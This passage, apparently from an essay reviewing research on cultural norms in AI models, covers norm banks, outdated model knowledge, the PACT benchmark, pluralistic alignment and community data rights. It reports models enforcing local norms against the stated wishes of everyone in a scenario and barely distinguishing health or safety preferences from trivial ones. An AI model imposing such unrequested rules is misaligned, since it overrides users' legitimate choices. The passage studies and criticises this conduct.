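That conclusion is milder than it sounds, because they use "stereotype" in the linguist William Labov's sense, for something people openly discuss, so a stereotype can be true. They also accept that such collections can be useful. The bigger problem is that these collections leave out the expectations nobody discusses. A survey that asks people about their own behaviour avoids part of this problem.

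Researchers already know about many of these weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues read the stated limitations of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. They found that 36% of the papers used nationality to separate cultures, 28% listed categories too coarse to capture variation within a group, and 14% listed the risk of collecting stereotypes as if they were knowledge.

They suggest localisation, which means adapting one application to a named audience instead of aiming for general cultural competence. The developer of a health chatbot, for example, might find that patients' medical literacy matters more than their nationality. This makes the problem smaller, but it is little help to the developer of a general assistant, whose users could be anyone.

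### What a fuller record can fix

Improving the written records of norms makes more sense than removing them, because removing them would not make a model neutral. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) describes models as speaking in an authoritative "voice from nowhere" that in practice suits a default type of user.

A record of a norm can include how much people vary and who was interviewed, such as "60 of 100 people interviewed in 2025, most of them over 50". Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, can help decide whether there is a shared norm to record. It uses the pattern of agreement between people to estimate whether they share one set of answers. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied it to World Values Survey data from 10 countries and found that models frequently either failed to form a consensus or greatly exaggerated it. A developer therefore can't rely on a model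 to supply variation that the record leaves out.

Recording the conditions under which a norm applies also helps, up to a point. Zhou and colleagues describe Asian American high school students who imitated a "foreign" way of speaking English, sometimes to accommodate immigrant relatives and sometimes to mock. A field recording who was listening would separate most of these cases. But a student who quotes a parent to a friend may be doing both at once, in a way that only the people present can recognize.

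Letting users dispute a norm helps when the norm is about them, but it doesn't help the people they are dealing with. The senior colleague in Shanghai may dislike ceremony, but he can't dispute the record of how much deference he expects because he will never see it.

### Records that go out of date

Everyday norms can change within a generation. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate 15 behaviours in 10 situations, such as singing on a bus or flirting at a funeral (*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, 2025). In the 26 societies where they could compare the ratings with a study from twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A developer therefore can't update an old norm bank by relaxing every rule a little. The participants'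 average age was 27, so their ratings may not represent what older people now expect.

Models' knowledge of norms also goes out of date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared how four models portrayed 40 countries with more than two decades of survey data. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but several years behind. In an example from *ChronoCulture* (2026), a benchmark covering 72 countries, Canadian survey answers shifted between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B predicted similar answers for both years. This favours explicit records, because a developer can correct an outdated entry without retraining a model.

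But a wrong record can be worse than none. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave three models a country's name and a norm that contradicted the real one. In all 75 countries, every model's answers matched the real norm less well than when it had only the country's name. Llama's alignment with the real norm ranged from 6.5% to 30.1% across countries. Each record should therefore include the date when people were asked about the norm, which may be long before it was added to the norm bank.

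### When the user wants something else

Even a current and accurate norm can conflict with what the user wants. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces a dataset, PACT, to test what models do in such cases. Each item describes a situation, an "actor" who must decide what to do, and a "receiver" whose country determines the local norm. The norms come from NormAd and CultureAtlas, and GPT-4o wrote a competing preference for each. In one example, guests in India often wait for the host before eating, but the actor would rather start while the food is hot.

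Borah and colleagues took 6,640 basic scenarios and varied whether the actor came from the receiver's country, a nearby one or a distant one, and whether each person was younger or older, male or female. That gives 48 versions of each, or 318,720 items in all. The model must either follow the norm or allow the preference, and neither answer counts as correct. The table shows how often each model allowed the preference, by the source of the norm.

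| Model | CultureAtlas (%) | NormAd (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.2 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The exact rates are unreliable, since Llama allowed the preference more than 74% of the time in another of the paper's analyses. The extremes are more stable, with Llama and GPT-5.4-mini generally the most flexible and Mistral almost always following the norm. A developer who switches models could therefore change the advice users get without changing the norm bank.

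The models often enforced norms that nobody in the scenario wanted. In tests of larger models, Borah and colleagues varied who preferred to set the norm aside. When only the actor did, the models allowed it 1.9% of the time. When both people did, the models allowed it only 26.2% of the time. Other people who might be present and care about the norm can hardly explain so many cases.

How serious a preference was made little difference to whether models allowed it. They allowed 23.5% of strong preferences, such as those about health, safety or privacy, and 24.4% of low-stakes ones, such as using whichever hand is free. Borah and colleagues sorted the preferences by keyword, so the categories are rough, but a sensible adviser would surely allow the strong ones noticeably more often.

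Llama's answers also varied by country. It allowed preferences most often for Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often for Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Across models, actors from the receiver's own country got less freedom than foreigners. This is partly reasonable, since people do tend to forgive visitors. But it gives the least support to people who disagree with a custom in their own country, and they are the people a uniform norm misdescribes.

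Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in five countries what they would do and what most people would consider appropriate. Brazilians said they would choose the preference over the norm 42.1% of the time, but thought most people would consider this appropriate only 30.0% of the time. For South Africans, the figures were 33.9% and 41.1%, so they followed norms more often than they thought necessary. An accurate record of what people approve of can therefore be a poor guide to what they do.

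Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, which Borah and colleagues take as a sign of variation within countries. Agreement about foreign scenarios may also have been higher because participants were told which option followed the local expectation, and those who knew nothing about the country could defer to that information. Whatever the reason, models were poor at identifying which scenarios divided people, with a correlation of at most 0.24.

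### A shared plate in Addis Ababa

In one PACT item, the norm is to eat doro wat, an Ethiopian chicken stew, from a shared serving, and the actor feels more comfortable with a separate portion. Suppose the reason is more serious. A woman who had a kidney transplant last year takes drugs that weaken her immune system, and her doctor has told her not to share plates. Her husband's relatives in Addis Ababa have invited her to a holiday lunch, and she asks a model how to behave. (The case is an illustration.)

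If a model follows the norm, its advice would be to eat from the shared dish, because refusing may seem cold. That would risk her health to spare the feelings of people who would almost certainly not want her to take the risk. If the model simply allows the preference, its advice would be to ask for her own plate. She would be safer, but if she gave no reason, her hosts might wonder how they had offended her.

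A better answer considers what the norm expresses without following it. If sharing a plate expresses closeness, she needs another way to express it. Her husband could call the day before, explain the medical reason and ask the hosts to set aside a portion for her before anyone starts eating. She could then sit with everyone else and eat the same stew. PACT doesn't include an option like this, though Borah and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions often involve compromise or explanation.

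The answer would change if she merely disliked sharing and the lunch was in memory of her husband's grandmother. The model might then reasonably encourage her to join in. To tell these cases apart, it needs to know her reason for not wanting to share and how much the custom matters to her hosts. NORMCRAFT took the norms from PACT but not the competing preferences, so its generator probably learned little about when to set a norm aside.

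### From reporting a view to recommending it

A model can turn a fact about people's opinions into advice in a few short steps. Suppose a manager asks whom to send to meet a client abroad:

1. "Many older clients there expect to deal with a man."
2. "Business there is conducted by men."
3. "Send David instead of Amina."

The first sentence may be true and useful. The second leaves out who holds the expectation. The third follows only if the company ought to do what those clients expect, and no survey can establish that. This assumption is unstated, so the manager may not notice it.

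*The Culture Within* provides some evidence of this slide. When the researchers gave three models norms about gender roles without naming a country, all three labelled them outdated stereotypes. When they named a country, the models accepted the same norms. The researchers' explanation is that naming a country lets a model treat the statement as a description of that place instead of a general claim it would reject as false. That reading is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to act on the norm. The samples were small, so the results show how the models usually behave but don't give precise rates.

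How a model should handle a discriminatory norm depends on who will bear the consequences. In another PACT item, an American woman visiting Afghanistan is deciding whether to cover her hair before going outside. The Afghan authorities enforce rules on women's dress, so a model that treated this as a matter of taste could put her in danger. It should explain the rule and the risk plainly, without endorsing the rule.

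In the manager's case, following the norm would disadvantage Amina, who isn't part of the conversation. The model can mention that some clients may expect a man, but it should advise against replacing her for that reason. It could suggest that the manager introduce her by her title, as the person with authority to decide, and ask her how she wants to handle the meeting.

Such norms should stay in the norm bank, because Amina may want to know what she will face. The record should include who holds the view and whom it harms, and the responder should be instructed to present the view as information, never as a recommendation.

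### Four ways to handle disagreement

Someone still has to decide which norms a model may recommend. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. It can adopt a particular perspective ("steerable" pluralism), present all the reasonable answers ("Overton" pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable ideas) or give each answer as often as a population does ("distributional" pluralism). A fourth position, which can be combined with any of these, keeps some standards fixed across cultures.

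The table applies them to a question from *AlignCultura* (2026), a project on cultural alignment: should alcohol be served at all family gatherings? The replies are illustrative.

| Position | Reply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Match the user's culture | "Families in your community usually don't serve it" | Can reduce a group to a stereotype |
| Present several views | Reasons for and against, with who tends to hold them | Can give weak views equal weight |
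| Reflect the spread of opinion | "Yes" as often as people in the population say yes | Repeats harmful views if they are common |
| Keep some standards fixed | Advice varies, but never includes pressing a guest to drink | Someone has to choose the standards |

Most methods in this field try to match the user's culture. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural alignment and personalisation as steering, which helps to explain why PACT's cases are hard, since a model can steer towards either the woman or her in-laws. When Veselovsky and colleagues steered models by adding the user's country to requests for stories, the stories became more stereotyped and more alike. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for one Gemma model but barely changed for GPT-4o.

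Presenting several views suits contested moral questions better. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A widely held discriminatory view meets that definition unless a further restriction, such as a safety rule, excludes it. The approach is also awkward for practical tasks, because the engineer in Shanghai needs one message to send.

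Reflecting the spread of opinion is useful for simulating a survey. It is an odd way to give advice, since each user would get one answer more or less at random, and telling them how opinion divides would be more helpful. Post-training can also make models worse at reflecting that spread. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' answers and people's, where 0 means identical. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 before post-training to 0.51 after. The distance between Japanese and American respondents was only 0.26.

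The usual objection to fixed standards is that they too reflect a particular culture. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) observes that early work on making models helpful and harmless often took a Western perspective. This is a good reason to keep the list of standards short and defend each item publicly, but a weaker reason to have no list, because then the majority's norms would determine how the minority is treated.

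Sorensen and colleagues also describe a way to choose between answers by asking a "jury" of people to rate them. If *n* jurors give an answer the ratings *j₁*, *j₂* and so on, its overall score is:

score = [(j₁^(1−α) + j₂^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) ÷ n]^(1 ÷ (1−α))

The number α sets how much weight unhappy jurors get. When α is 0, the score is the ordinary average. As α grows, the score approaches the lowest rating. (When α is exactly 1, the score is the geometric mean.) Suppose three people rate two replies to a question about a local custom:

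| Reply | Ratings | α = 0 | α = 1 | Very large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow the custom" | 9, 9, 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| "Here is the custom, and how to decline politely" | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5 |

The plain average favours the first reply, although one juror finds it nearly worthless. Giving that juror more weight favours the second. The formula doesn't determine the right value of α or who should sit on the jury, but developers who use it have to state both choices.

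For everyday etiquette, a sensible default is to explain the local norm and then fit the advice to the person who asked. For contested moral questions, a model should present several views and say how much support each has. In both cases, it needs a few fixed limits to protect people who are not in the conversation.

### Who may collect the knowledge

Communities have little legal control over records of their customs. Copyright generally protects the wording of a book but not the facts in it, so a publisher can hold the copyright to a dictionary of symbols without the people who use those symbols having any rights over it. The people whose TikTok comments went into CultureBank probably did not expect anyone to train a model on what they wrote.

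Indigenous organisations have developed the clearest alternative. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's CARE Principles (2019) call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected recordings from Māori speakers to build speech recognition and licenses the data on terms meant to ensure that Māori benefit.

If a norm bank followed these principles, a community could decide what to share and correct what others have written about it. Some knowledge, such as the meaning of a ritual object, may be meant only for certain members, and a developer should leave it out even if it appears in an old ethnography.

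Community control can conflict with the interests of individual members. The leaders who speak for a community may be older men who prefer to leave out the views of women or young people who reject a custom. A developer should therefore ask the community's representatives for permission, but also interview members separately and let them disagree anonymously.

How a norm is stored affects how much control a community keeps over it. If the community withdraws permission, a developer can delete the norm from a retrieval system the same day, but nobody can recall copies of a trained model that others have already downloaded. A community that is unsure about sharing its knowledge could reasonably allow retrieval but refuse training.
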